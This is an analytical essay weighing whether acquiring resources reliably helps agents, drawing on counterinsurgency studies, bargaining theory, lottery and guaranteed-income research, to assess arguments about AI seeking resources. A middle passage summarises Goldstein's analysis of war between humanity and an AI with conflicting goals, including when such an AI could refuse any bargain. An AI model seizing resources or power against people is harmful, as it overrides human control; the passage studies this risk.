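Vehicles aren't a counterexample to the free-resource claim, because they aren't free. An American tank needs a crew of four, and in an army of fixed size those four soldiers can't patrol on foot. The finding does count against the worth-the-cost claim, since many states seem to have paid heavily for equipment that made them worse at fighting insurgents. They may still have been right to buy it if they also feared an attack by a neighbor's tanks.

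Lyall and Wilson also included a standard index of national power in their analysis. It combines a state's share of the world's population, soldiers, military spending, energy use and iron production. States with higher scores were more likely to beat insurgents before 1918. In most of the calculations for the years since, the score made no clear difference.

### Foot soldiers in Cyprus

Other researchers think the change was political. In their view, the spread of the idea that nations should govern themselves made local elites less willing to work with foreign rulers, gave insurgents standing abroad, and made governments more reluctant to use force. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers were much less likely to win, so both explanations could be partly right. Later statistical studies have given mixed results on mechanisation.

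*Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (2021) tests Lyall and Wilson's theory on the Cyprus Emergency of 1955–59, when Greek Cypriot insurgents called EOKA fought British rule to unite the island with Greece. If the theory is right, the British should have done well. By the end of 1956 they had nearly 31,000 soldiers in Cyprus, no tanks, and at most 60 light scout cars, which they sometimes swapped for mules in the mountains. EOKA had about 300 trained fighters and 750 helpers in the villages.

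The British still couldn't get Greek Cypriots to trust them or volunteer information. EOKA had spies in the police and murdered officers who investigated it. As Greek officers resigned or stopped investigating, the government recruited replacements from the Turkish minority, few of whom spoke Greek or knew anyone in the Greek community. The British eventually got good intelligence without winning people over.

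A single case can't overturn a statistical tendency, but Cyprus suggests that putting more soldiers on foot isn't enough. Lyall and Wilson place Britain in their second most mechanised group for this war because they counted the whole British Army, but the garrison in Cyprus had more than 500 soldiers per vehicle, which would put it in the second least mechanised group. If their figures are similarly wrong for other colonial wars, the estimated effect of mechanisation could be too high or too low.

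### What force can take and what it can't

The British governor of Cyprus, Sir John Harding, defined victory as a situation in which the Cypriots, once free to choose, would stay in the Commonwealth and reject union with Greece. Thirty thousand soldiers could search every house on the island, but they couldn't make that choice for the Cypriots. Cyprus became independent in 1960.

The American political scientist Patricia Sullivan argued in 2007 that the outcome of such wars depends heavily on what the strong side wants. She studied military interventions by the major powers since 1945 and separated aims that a state can achieve by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government, from aims that require the other side to change its behaviour. Strong states usually succeeded at the first kind. They failed mainly at the second, because the weak side decides how much punishment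 to take before complying.

The two American wars against Iraq fit her distinction. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States set out to drive the Iraqi army from Kuwait and did so. In 2003 the Americans removed the Iraqi government within weeks, then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept a new one. The resources were similar throughout, but this last task required the cooperation of Iraqis.

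This narrows the resource-advantage claim. A side's resources are a good guide to whether it can take something, but a poor guide to whether it can make somebody else agree. Guerrilla victories are therefore less reassuring about AI, because the chess robot in Omohundro's example seeks computers and energy, neither of which has to consent to being used. If the robot's plans depended on people continuing to work for it, it would face something more like Harding's problem.

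### A better measure of strength

Some of the upsets in Arreguín-Toft's count may not have been upsets. Michael Beckley, another American political scientist, argued in 2018 that the usual measures of national power count everything a country has without subtracting what it needs to keep going. A billion poor farmers produce a great deal in total but eat most of it. Beckley proposed multiplying a country's total output (GDP) by its output per person, so that a large economy counts for more when its people are also rich.

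Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year, and country B has 50 million who each produce $20,000. Their total outputs are equal, but B is twenty times stronger by Beckley's measure. If 1% of each population is in the armed forces, A is 400 times stronger by Arreguín-Toft's formula, before halving. A victory by B would therefore count as a win for the stronger side under Beckley's measure and for the weaker side under Arreguín-Toft's.

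Nineteenth-century China resembled country A. It had far more people and soldiers than Britain and a larger economy, yet Britain defeated it in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. Beckley compared his measure with the standard ones on long great-power rivalries and on two centuries of disputes and wars, and his was better at identifying the winner. Lyall and Wilson's study uses one of the indexes he criticises, so resources may matter more than their results suggest.

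His measure probably supports the claim less well for insurgencies. Lyall and Wilson also included energy use per person, a rough guide to how developed a country is, and found no clear link between it and victory in any period. Vietnam also remains an upset, since the United States was both much bigger than North Vietnam and much richer per person.

### The wars that never happened

The figures so far cover only confrontations that became wars. Weak sides often avoid fighting when they have no hope of winning, and the data omit those confrontations. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours. Germany's greater resources got it what it wanted, but so few people died that the invasion alone would fall far below the usual death threshold for a war.

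An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 confrontations between a strong and a weak side. The weak side would have a 5% chance of winning a war in 60 of them and a 50% chance in the other 40. If it gives way in the 60 and fights in the 40, the strong side wins 20 of the 40 wars. A historian who looked only at wars would conclude that resources made no difference, even though the strong side got its way in 80 of the 100 confrontations.

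Another gap in the records has a similar effect. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies from before 1900 and say that this is surely too few, partly because some incumbents may have destroyed the rebels and their whole society, leaving little evidence behind. Any insurgencies missing for this reason would have been victories for the stronger side.

Strong sides choose their wars as well. In nearly all of Arreguín-Toft's cases the strong side attacked first, and states presumably prefer to attack enemies they expect to beat. The data therefore also omit cases where resources fail to get results, such as when a great power leaves a small, mountainous neighbour alone because conquering it would be too much trouble. These omissions could make the data overstate or understate the value of resources. Overall, the data probably understate it, because weak states give way to much stronger neighbours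 so often that it is seldom reported, but nobody has a complete list of confrontations to check this against.

Selection might also explain part of the decline. By 1900 European empires had already conquered many of the places they could conquer easily. If later wars were mostly against people with a real chance of holding out, strong sides would have won less often even if resources helped as much as before.

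### Why a likely winner may prefer a deal

The American political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why even an army that expects to win has a reason not to fight. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 in total, and the strong side would win a war with probability p. Fighting costs the strong side a and the weak side b. The strong side can then expect p − a from a war, and the weak side 1 − p − b. If they can divide the prize and neither enjoys gambling, both do better from any deal that gives the strong side a share x, where

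p − a < x < p + b.

If the prize is worth 1, the strong side has a 90% chance of winning, and losses from fighting are 0.1 for the strong side and 0.05 for the weak, then the strong side expects 0.8 from a war and the weak side 0.05. Both do better with a deal that splits the prize 85 to 15. The strong side gains from any deal that gives it more than 0.8, and the weak side gains from any deal that gives the strong side less than 0.95. The gap between these limits is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a deal is always possible when fighting causes any loss.

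The strong side's resources still help it, since a higher p gets it a larger share in a deal. A list of wars doesn't show this benefit because it leaves out deals made without fighting. Under the model, the worth-the-cost claim also doesn't imply that the strong side should fight. Seizing the prize yields 0.8, which is better than leaving it alone, but it is a mistake when the strong side can get 0.85 without a fight.

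In this model, wars happen when something prevents the deal, such as disagreement about who would win. If the weak side thinks the strong side has only a 60% chance of winning, it will give up at most 0.65, while the strong side insists on at least 0.8. American strategy in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency after enough casualties. By 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded that reaching that point would have meant something close to genocide. Disagreements like this are most likely when soldiers and money predict the result poorly, so the wars that states fight tend to include those whose outcomes are hard to predict from resources.

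In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this model to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity, have goals that conflict with ours and can plan around what people will do. He accepts Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that such systems would seek more resources whatever their final goals. He then asks whether this would lead to violence, since most conflicts don't end in war. An AI with a good chance of winning could still do better by bargaining.

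However, he thinks the obstacles to a deal would be larger than usual. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and the two sides might reason differently from the same evidence, so they could easily disagree about who would win. They would also struggle to agree on limits to the fighting. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare.

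Changes in power create a different problem. Suppose people would have an 80% chance of winning a war against an AI today but only a 30% chance in two years, because the AI is improving, and that fighting reduces each side's expected share of what is at stake by 0.1. Fighting now would give people an expected share of 0.7. In two years, the AI will have no reason to leave them more than 0.4, whatever it promises today. If people expect to live with that smaller share for long enough, they may prefer to fight now, even though a lasting deal would be better for both sides. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow, as well as measuring them better.

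His argument applies only while the two sides are roughly matched. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, and he excludes AI systems that are as far above people as people are above ants. For such a system, the chance of winning, p, would be close to 1 and the cost of fighting close to 0. If p were 99.9% and the cost were 0.1% of what was in dispute, the system would reject any deal that gave it less than 99.8%.

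## What money and foreign aid do for insurgents

Rich and poor sides in a war differ in more than their resources, so counting wars can't isolate the effect of resources. A better test compares insurgents with similar insurgents who have less, or with themselves in a year when they had less. The war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 allows such a test because the Taliban got part of their income from opium, and the opium crop depends on the weather.

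### Good and bad years for opium

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, held Kabul from 1996 until an American-led invasion drove them out in 2001. They regrouped in Pakistan and began attacking across Afghanistan in 2006. Afghan farmers harvest most of their opium between April and June. In June, Taliban commanders came back from Pakistan to collect a tax, typically a tenth of the crop, which farmers could pay in cash, opium, motorcycles or weapons. Fighters handed out receipts so that nobody paid twice. Most of the money stayed with the district commander, who spent it on weapons, wages and informants for the fighting season, which lasted until September.

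In *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, Sonin and Wright (2024) used this calendar to estimate what richer Taliban units could do. They predicted each district's opium harvest from its soil, rainfall and temperatures rather than using the amount actually grown, because the Taliban may have encouraged the crop where they were already strong. They adjusted this prediction for the previous year's national harvest, since a big harvest lowers the next year's price. They then compared each of 398 districts with itself in other years between 2006 and 2014, after removing changes that affected the whole country, such as the arrival of more foreign troops.

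The data on outcomes come from declassified American military records. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of raising a district's suitability for opium by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.

| Outcome in the fighting season | Effect |
|---|---|
| All combat | +0.20 |
| Close-range gun battles | +0.20 |
| Roadside bombs | +0.25 |
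| Mortar and other long-range attacks | about 0 |
| New tactics that soldiers reported | +0.24 |
| Hoax bombs | +0.24 |
| Attacks by infiltrators in the Afghan forces | +0.15 |
| Attacks on several targets at once | +0.30 |
| Attacks causing damage or casualties, government forces | +0.14 |
| Attacks causing damage or casualties, foreign coalition forces | +0.29 |

These effects are moderate, and the one for gun battles isn't significant at the 5% level. Extra income went with harder kinds of attack as well as more fighting, and it made the most difference against the best-equipped enemy.

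Sonin and Wright think information explains much of this. Suppose the government guards one of two posts at random, an attack on the unguarded post succeeds half the time, and an attack on the guarded post always fails. Rebels who can afford two attacks and don't know which post is guarded should attack each once, which gives them a 50% chance of at least one success. If they pay a scout who is right 80% of the time, they should send both attacks to the post he recommends, which raises their chance to 60%. Better information therefore leads to more concentrated attacks, and the Taliban's attacks did become more concentrated in places and years with better conditions for opium.

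In 2006, foreign and Afghan troops caught insurgents watching bases or patrols in 70 of Afghanistan's 398 districts. The estimated effect of opium on combat was about ten times as large in those districts as elsewhere, although both estimates have wide margins of error. The value of extra money therefore seems to depend on what else a unit has, because scouts help a commander decide where to send an expensive attack that might otherwise be wasted.

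The 70 districts may also be places where the Taliban were generally better organised. Sonin and Wright partly addressed this by accounting for where the Taliban had been in control in 1996, and most of their results held. Good weather for opium also enriches farmers and smugglers, who then have more to protect from the government, so some of the extra fighting may have come from them and not from Taliban spending. Because nobody chose which districts got the rain, this is still some of the best evidence for the free-resource claim in war.

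### Twenty years and the fall of Kabul

*Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes safe havens as among the most useful forms of outside support. The Taliban, for example, had a refuge in Pakistan, where they ran small hospitals for wounded fighters. A finance committee based in the south-west of the country audited their commanders.

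Taliban leaders didn't publish accounts, so their income can only be estimated. OODA Loop's *Taliban*, an undated briefing from an intelligence news service, attributes at least 40% of their funding to opium. The UN's drugs office estimated that by 2006 the drug trade accounted for more than half of Afghanistan's national income, so taxing it was worthwhile. But the Afghan government and its allies had far more money. At the height of the war, around 2011, the United States was spending roughly $100 billion a year on it, about five times what the Afghan economy produced.

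The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, even though the Afghan army still outnumbered the Taliban on paper and had better equipment. This is a counterexample to the resource-advantage claim, and in one respect a clearer one than Vietnam, where the final offensive used Soviet and Chinese tanks and artillery.

It had also just lost much of what made that equipment useful, including American air support and the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft. RAND studied 89 insurgencies to learn how such wars end and, according to Inside Defense's summary, found that governments tend to lose when their outside support disappears mid-campaign. South Vietnam had fallen in similar circumstances. A government that has built its army around somebody else's resources may be worse off without them than one that never had them, because it hasn't learned to fight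 any other way.

The Nation's *The Drug That Makes the Taliban Possible* goes further and argues that efforts to pacify Afghanistan failed largely because the United States couldn't control the growing income from heroin. The opium study measures how well Taliban units fought, so it doesn't establish this. A poorer Taliban with a refuge in Pakistan might still have outlasted an enemy that could withdraw.

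### Cutting insurgents off

If resources help insurgents, insurgents who lose them should do worse. RAND tested this in *Paths to Victory* (2013), which covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2008. The study looked at "tangible support", meaning an insurgency's ability to replace its fighters, equipment and money. In an earlier round of the project, which covered 30 insurgencies, the definition also included intelligence and sanctuary.

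Every government that won reduced the insurgents' tangible support, had a flexible army, and showed real commitment to the fight, according to The Strategist's review of the findings, *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*. No government that lost had all three. Paul and Clarke's *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008* reports that in the first 30 cases, the ability to cut tangible support predicted a government's success better than any other single factor. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) ranks it above popular support.

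The pattern is less decisive than it seems, because part of it is nearly true by definition. An insurgency that can no longer replace its fighters has nearly lost already, and a government that is winning for other reasons will find it easier to block roads and deter recruits. The finding also does not rule out insurgents winning after they lose their supplies, if the government lacks one of the other two strengths.

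The effect of foreign aid is easier to see in wars where a border opened or closed partway through. In Algeria, the nationalist FLN rebelled against France in 1954 and at first had few weapons beyond those it captured. In March 1956 France gave independence to neighbouring Morocco and Tunisia, which let in Arab military aid, and Tunisia became the rebels' main base. The French then built the Morice Line, an electrified fence with mines and sensors along both borders. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider 2014) cites estimates that the line reduced infiltration by as much as 90%. By 1960 only a few thousand fighters were still active inside Algeria, against 500,000 French troops.

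France nevertheless gave Algeria independence in 1962. The rebels needed supplies to fight and lost the military campaign when they were cut off from them, but this didn't make the French willing to stay. The war therefore supports the free-resource claim and counts against the resource-advantage claim. It also shows how a resource can fail to help, since more rifles would have helped little while most of the rebel army was stuck behind the fence in Tunisia.

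Greece is a better example of rebels losing support for reasons that began outside the country. Communist rebels there had camps, hospitals and supply depots across the border in Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia closed that border in 1949, after falling out with the Soviet Union, and the rebels lost soon afterwards. The closure wasn't the only reason, since they were already under pressure from a Greek army with American equipment.

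### Foreign help and the wars that rebels lost

The American military analyst Jeffrey Record argues that writers on unequal wars have paid too little attention to foreign help. Mack attributed the weaker side's victories to stronger will, and Arreguín-Toft to its choice of strategy. In a 2006 article quoted in *What allows insurgencies to succeed* (Miller, 2006), Record replied that even the most determined and cunning insurgents need weapons. Foreign help can even make the insurgents the stronger side.

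Record, in *Beating Goliath*, examined eleven insurgent wars since 1775 and found that outside help was associated with insurgent success more consistently than any other factor. He found few if any victories without it, except over the most decrepit governments. Cuba is the usual exception, because its regime was so corrupt that Fidel Castro's guerrillas could win without a foreign sponsor. Record doesn't claim that help guarantees victory. *The Proverbial Contest*, a 2007 review of the book in Small Wars Journal, lists as his first conclusion that the stronger side usually wins.

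This argument has a gap, because Record chose wars to explain why the weaker side won. If losing insurgents received just as much help, help doesn't explain the victories. Lawrence (2016), in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, also included insurgents who lost. The percentages below come from his count of 83 conflicts, nearly all since the Second World War, leaving out two he couldn't classify.

| Outside help for insurgents | Conflicts | Insurgents won | Government side won |
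|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 23 | 30% | 48% |
| Some | 44 | 41% | 45% |
| Considerable | 14 | 36% | 64% |

Lawrence found no correlation between outside help for insurgents and the outcome. The result was the same when he dropped peacekeeping operations and other cases that weren't clearly insurgencies, and when he looked only at insurgencies against foreign forces. But Lyall and Wilson found in their larger set of insurgencies that incumbents were more likely to lose when the insurgents had outside support.

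A count like Lawrence's could miss a real benefit if foreign sponsors mostly help insurgents who are in trouble. Suppose sponsors help 20 movements that would otherwise have a 20% chance of winning, and the help doubles it to 40%. They ignore another 20 movements that already have a 40% chance. Eight movements win in each group, so the help appears useless. If sponsors instead prefer to back likely winners, a count would exaggerate the benefit. The opium study avoids both problems, but it measures success in battle rather than whether insurgents win the war.

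Foreign governments can transform how insurgents fight. Lockyer (2008), in *Foreign Intervention and Warfare in Civil Wars*, describes Afghan tribesmen who ambushed government troops in 1978 with slingshots, axes and antique British guns. Less than ten years later, some of the same groups were firing missiles at Kabul, though the country had no arms industry beyond village blacksmiths. But he finds that the effects of foreign help have varied from war to war.

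The evidence from foreign aid therefore supports the free-resource claim only in part. Aid makes insurgents better armed and often more dangerous, but better weapons don't reliably bring them to power. The worth-the-cost claim is harder to judge, because aid makes insurgents dependent on a sponsor who may stop sending it. RAND's study of 89 insurgencies found that losing a state sponsor cripples them. Aid may still be worth accepting, since a movement that would have collapsed without it loses nothing by depending on it for a while.

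### Who joins a rich rebellion

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that wealth can make a rebel movement worse. Rebel leaders want recruits who believe in the cause, but they can't easily tell who does. A poor movement can offer only hardship now and the promise of a better country later, which puts off anyone who mainly wants money. A rich movement can pay its fighters, so it attracts opportunists as well.

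Suppose a movement needs 100 fighters and there are 100 believers in the area. If it has no money, only the believers volunteer. If it offers wages, 300 opportunists apply too, and leaders who can't tell them apart will recruit about 25 believers and 75 opportunists. The opportunists are harder to discipline and more likely to rob villagers, who then have less reason to hide the rebels or give them information.

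Weinstein compared rebels in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army started with few weapons, relied on villagers for food and kept fairly strict discipline. Renamo, in Mozambique, had Rhodesian and later South African support and treated civilians brutally. The comparison within Peru is closer because it is between parts of the same Maoist movement, Shining Path. The branch in the Upper Huallaga valley, which had money from the coca trade, was less disciplined than the movement elsewhere.

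These cases aren't counterexamples to the free-resource claim, because the money also attracts bad recruits, like the gift that attracts burglars. The money would have helped Renamo's leaders if they could have kept it and still recruited only believers. Weinstein's finding counts more against the worth-the-cost claim, since a movement that depends on villagers may lose more from its recruits' bad behaviour than it gains from better weapons.

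It is uncertain how far this applies outside his cases. By his account, a movement as rich in opium as the Taliban should have filled up with opportunists, and it may partly have done so. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, cites reports from 2007 that some Taliban units ran drug production alongside the insurgency. But the movement didn't become merely a drug business, and its finance committee could demote commanders whose accounts were irregular or send them to less desirable fronts. Belief may also help. Marxist rebels fought unusually long and intense wars against relatively strong governments, and Balcells and Kalyvas, in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, find that outside aid alone can't account for this.

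### When rebels prefer profit

Money can change what rebels want, unlike a border fence, which only stops them from using rifles held on the other side. In a model summarised in Inkstick Media's *Rebel Reliance*, the political scientist Bryce Reeder and three colleagues divide a rebellion into three phases according to how much its resources bring in. Rebels with few resources are vulnerable and avoid battle. With a steady income, they grow bold and attack the government. If their holdings become productive enough, they may lose interest in the war and concentrate on making money, even though the injustice that started the rebellion remains.

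The first two phases fit the opium study, in which better conditions for opium led to more fighting. The third would reverse that pattern at high enough incomes, so under the model, extra money helps the cause only up to a point.

Rebels who stop fighting haven't necessarily changed their goals. Suppose a commander values ruling the country at 100. While he is poor, an offensive has a 10% chance of success and he would lose an income he values at 3, so he attacks. Once he is rich, the chance is 20%, but he would lose an income he values at 30, so he stays at home. He wanted both power and money in each case, but being rich gave him more to lose. A movement can also change direction without any member changing his mind, if opportunists replace the believers, as in Weinstein's account.

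If a movement's goals do change, whether the money helped depends on whose goals we use. A movement that set out to free its country and ends up running timber or drugs has done badly by its founders' standards and perhaps very well by its present members'. This question doesn't arise in the formal argument for the free-resource claim, which assumes that the goal stays the same. Founders who foresaw the change would have a reason to refuse the money, or to accept it only with safeguards like the Taliban's audits. Keeping one's present goals is on the usual list of convergent instrumental goals, as is acquiring resources, and here the two conflict.

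Rebels in the third phase have stopped fighting and given up their original cause, but they keep collecting resources, so their case doesn't support critics of the no-limit claim either.

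## What people do with more money, and how much they want

Rebels who give up their cause for profit still want more money. Most people cut back on work sooner, like the couple who retired at sixty. Critics take this as proof that human wants have limits, but a person who turns down overtime may want the money and dislike the work. To separate the desire for money from the dislike of work, economists study people who receive money without working for it.

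### Lottery winners

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compares Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning in the same draw, so that only luck decided who got the large prizes. Equal chances matter because people who buy many tickets win more often and may also differ from other people in how much they work. The sample has about 200,000 people, many of whom held savings accounts that awarded prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s, so the results aren't only about keen gamblers.

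A lottery prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) is worth almost six years of disposable income to a typical Swede. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that winning it cut yearly earnings by 5.5% of the sample average and the working week by 1.3 hours. The cut came almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Only about two winners in a hundred stopped working altogether for each million kronor won. By retirement, the average winner had given up roughly 9 kronor of after-tax income for every 100 won.

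Americans reacted more strongly to winning. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) followed 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 in state lotteries, and compared them with people who won in later years. The median winner gained about $44,000 after tax, and about one in ten gained more than $200,000. On average, winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%.

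Golosov and colleagues also estimated what a household does with an extra dollar of unearned income. On average, it earns 50 cents less, which saves 10 cents in tax, and spends 60 cents more. Households in the poorest quarter spend most of the extra income, while those in the richest quarter use more of it to work less.

Other winners kept working, but for less pay. An extra $10,000 a year of unearned income raised the chance that someone moved to a lower-paying employer by about two percentage points, and lowered the chance of moving to a better-paying one by about the same amount. Golosov and colleagues suspect these people were choosing more pleasant jobs.

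For each $100 of winnings, households earned about $2.30 less a year in the United States and about $1.30 less in Sweden. The size of the drop is therefore not fixed by human nature, and local rules probably explain part of the difference. For example, Sweden's pension system steers most people towards retiring at 65, and winning made little difference to when people over 50 retired there.

### A thousand dollars a month

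Poor people have more unmet needs, which might lead them to keep working when they receive extra money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two American states. For three years, two charities made monthly payments to 3,000 people on low incomes, with 1,000 randomly assigned to receive $1,000 and the other 2,000 to receive $50. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

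People who got the larger payment worked one or two hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients who had a job or wanted one was about four percentage points lower. Recipients' incomes, not counting the payments, were about $1,800 a year lower, or about 5%.

Vivalt and colleagues asked participants to keep time diaries on a phone app. The diaries showed that most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work, and they didn't find better jobs, although the payments gave them longer to search.

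Permanent payments might have had a larger effect, because people who know the money will stop have a reason to stay employed. Recipients did search more for work in the final year.

Large trials support this result, though the average across trials of all sizes seems to contradict it. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers 30 American trials that assigned payments at random and reported on employment. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, the payments lowered the share of people in work by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Across all 30 trials, they raised it by an average of 0.8 points. The large trials deserve more weight because most of the others were small and lost touch with many participants.

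### Buying time

People who work less after a windfall may still want more money. Suppose a woman can work up to 100 hours a week at $20 an hour. Her utility is ln(c) + ln(f), where c is her weekly spending in dollars, f is her free hours out of the 100, and ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm never stops rising, but it rises more and more slowly, so she always wants more money and more free time, though each extra dollar or hour matters less than the last.

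To get the combination of goods and free time that suits her best, she adds her unearned income to the $2,000 she could earn by working every available hour. She spends half the total on goods and takes the other half as free time, valued at $20 an hour. Once her unearned income reaches $2,000, the free-time half covers all her available hours, so she stops working.

| Unearned income per week | Hours worked | Earnings | Spending |
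|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 | 45 | $900 | $1,100 |
| $1,000 | 25 | $500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |

For each extra dollar of unearned income, she earns 50 cents less, as American households do on average, and at $2,000 a week she stops working. But she never has all the money she wants. If her unearned income rose to $3,000 a week, she would spend all of it and be better off. Like the chess robot that stopped at two computers, she stops earning because of what she would have to give up to get more, which in her case is free time.

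Time is a physical resource. Money can't lengthen the week, but it gives the woman control over more of it, so she is exchanging one resource for another. The lottery studies therefore don't contradict the free-resource claim. They do count against the no-limit claim about all agents, because anyone who has to work for money will at some point benefit more from an extra hour off than from another hour's pay.

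The participants in the guaranteed-income trial mostly used their free time to enjoy themselves, which for many people is a final goal. Spending resources on a final goal isn't a counterexample to the claim about resources, because being able to do this is what makes resources useful. But we shouldn't defend the claim by calling everything people buy a resource, because if even enjoyment counted as one, nothing anyone did could be evidence against the claim.

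The woman's behaviour also depends on her having to earn the money herself, which an agent with Bostrom's self-copying probes wouldn't have to do.

### Taxi drivers who go home early

The woman in the example would happily take more money if it came more easily. But in 1997 Colin Camerer and three other economists reported that some New York taxi drivers seemed to work less when money came more easily. The drivers kept their fares after paying for the cab and fuel, and could choose when to stop. In two of the three sets of records the economists examined, drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with roughly 10% fewer hours.

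Camerer and his colleagues suggested that these drivers set a loose daily earnings target and went home when they reached it. Suppose a driver's target is $240. On a slow day he makes $20 an hour and drives twelve hours. On a busy day he makes $30 an hour and stops after eight. Over the two days he earns $480 in twenty hours. In the same time he would have earned $500 by driving ten hours each day, or $520 by driving eight hours on the slow day and twelve on the busy one.

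A driver like this works the fewest hours when money is easiest to earn. He is probably making a mistake by his own standards, because a different schedule would earn him more money without taking any more of his time. His behavior is therefore probably weak evidence against the worth-the-cost claim, which is about what would serve an agent's goals, since an agent that plans badly can fail to do what would serve them.

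Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, doubted that targets explained the pattern. One problem is that researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing the day's takings by the hours worked. If a driver takes $200 in eight hours but the record wrongly shows ten, his hourly earnings appear to be $20 instead of $25. The error makes the day look longer and worse paid, so enough errors like this could create the pattern even if no driver had a target. Camerer and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

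In 2005 Farber used records from 21 drivers to look at each point where a driver had just dropped off a passenger and could either continue or go home. The hours already worked predicted the decision well, but the money already earned made little difference. In 2008 he tested a model that included income targets. To fit the data, a driver's target would have to change a lot from one day to the next, and most shifts would have ended before the driver reached it.

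Farber later obtained records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. In a 2015 paper, he found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have predicted the rise. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to respond more.

In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported that drivers are more likely to stop after earning more than usual, mainly when the extra money has come in recently. An unexpectedly good fare therefore has more effect late in a shift than near the start. To explain this, they propose that drivers' earnings targets adjust during the day, which could reconcile many of the earlier results.

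Targets probably influence when some drivers go home, but Farber's complete records make it unlikely that targets are the main reason. Even a driver with a strict target comes back to work the next day. His target limits what he tries to earn in a shift, and is weak evidence of how much he would like to own.

### How much people say they want

In 2022 the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno published a survey of 7,860 people in 33 countries on six continents. They asked people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it. People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the chance of winning was the same for each.

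Someone with unlimited wants should choose the highest prize, $100 billion. In every country, only a minority chose it, from around a tenth of people to around two-fifths. In most of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. Having $10 million would make someone very rich, but it is one ten-thousandth of the highest prize.

This tests the free-resource claim more directly than the lottery studies do, because the extra money required no work. A person who chooses $10 million over $100 billion seems to regard the other $99.99 billion as worthless, or even harmful.

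There are several ways to defend the claim against this result. Someone might turn down $100 billion for fear of kidnappers or quarrels with relatives, in which case the money is like the gift that attracts burglars. Someone else might turn it down to seem modest. The question also asked about a person's own ideal life, so someone who wanted billions to cure malaria may have left that out. The money was also hypothetical.

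These probably explain some of the answers, but I see no reason to think they explain them all. The simplest reading is that many people couldn't think of anything more to buy.

The survey is therefore some of the best evidence from humans against the free-resource claim, at least for goals that concern only a person's own life. The figures for individual countries are rough, since the average sample per country was fewer than 240 people.

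### Income and happiness

People can be wrong about what would make them happy, so it also matters whether people with more money actually feel happier. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed a large American survey and found that people's day-to-day feelings improved with household income up to about $75,000 a year, then levelled off. But in a 2021 study, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and found that average happiness kept rising with income well past that level.

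Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In a 2023 paper, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data, separating less happy people from happier ones. Among the unhappiest 15 to 20%, misery eased as income rose to about $100,000 and hardly changed after that. For most other people happiness kept rising with income, and for the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had found a plateau because their questions mainly measured unhappiness.

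Median happiness was only about five points higher, on a scale of 100, at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Happiness rose roughly with the logarithm of income, like the utility of the woman who could work 100 hours, so each doubling of income went with a gain of a little over one point. An extra $125,000 on an income of $125,000 therefore went with about the same gain as an extra $15,000 on an income of $15,000.

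Someone who cares only about feeling happy could therefore sensibly refuse a job that doubled a large salary but took up their weekends. The extra money would still have some value to them, so this supports the explanation that people stop seeking more money because of what they would have to give up to get it. It doesn't show what happens at very high incomes, where there is little data.

These results are correlations, and may arise because cheerful people earn more. Studies of people who received money at random have had mixed results. In the guaranteed-income trial, recipients felt better than the control group in the first year but not in the second. A 2020 follow-up to the Swedish lottery study found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their happiness was smaller.

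### Foragers with few possessions

All of these people live in economies full of things to buy. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that this distorts our idea of human wants. He called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" at a conference in 1966 and in his book *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He wrote that people can become affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers had done so by wanting little.

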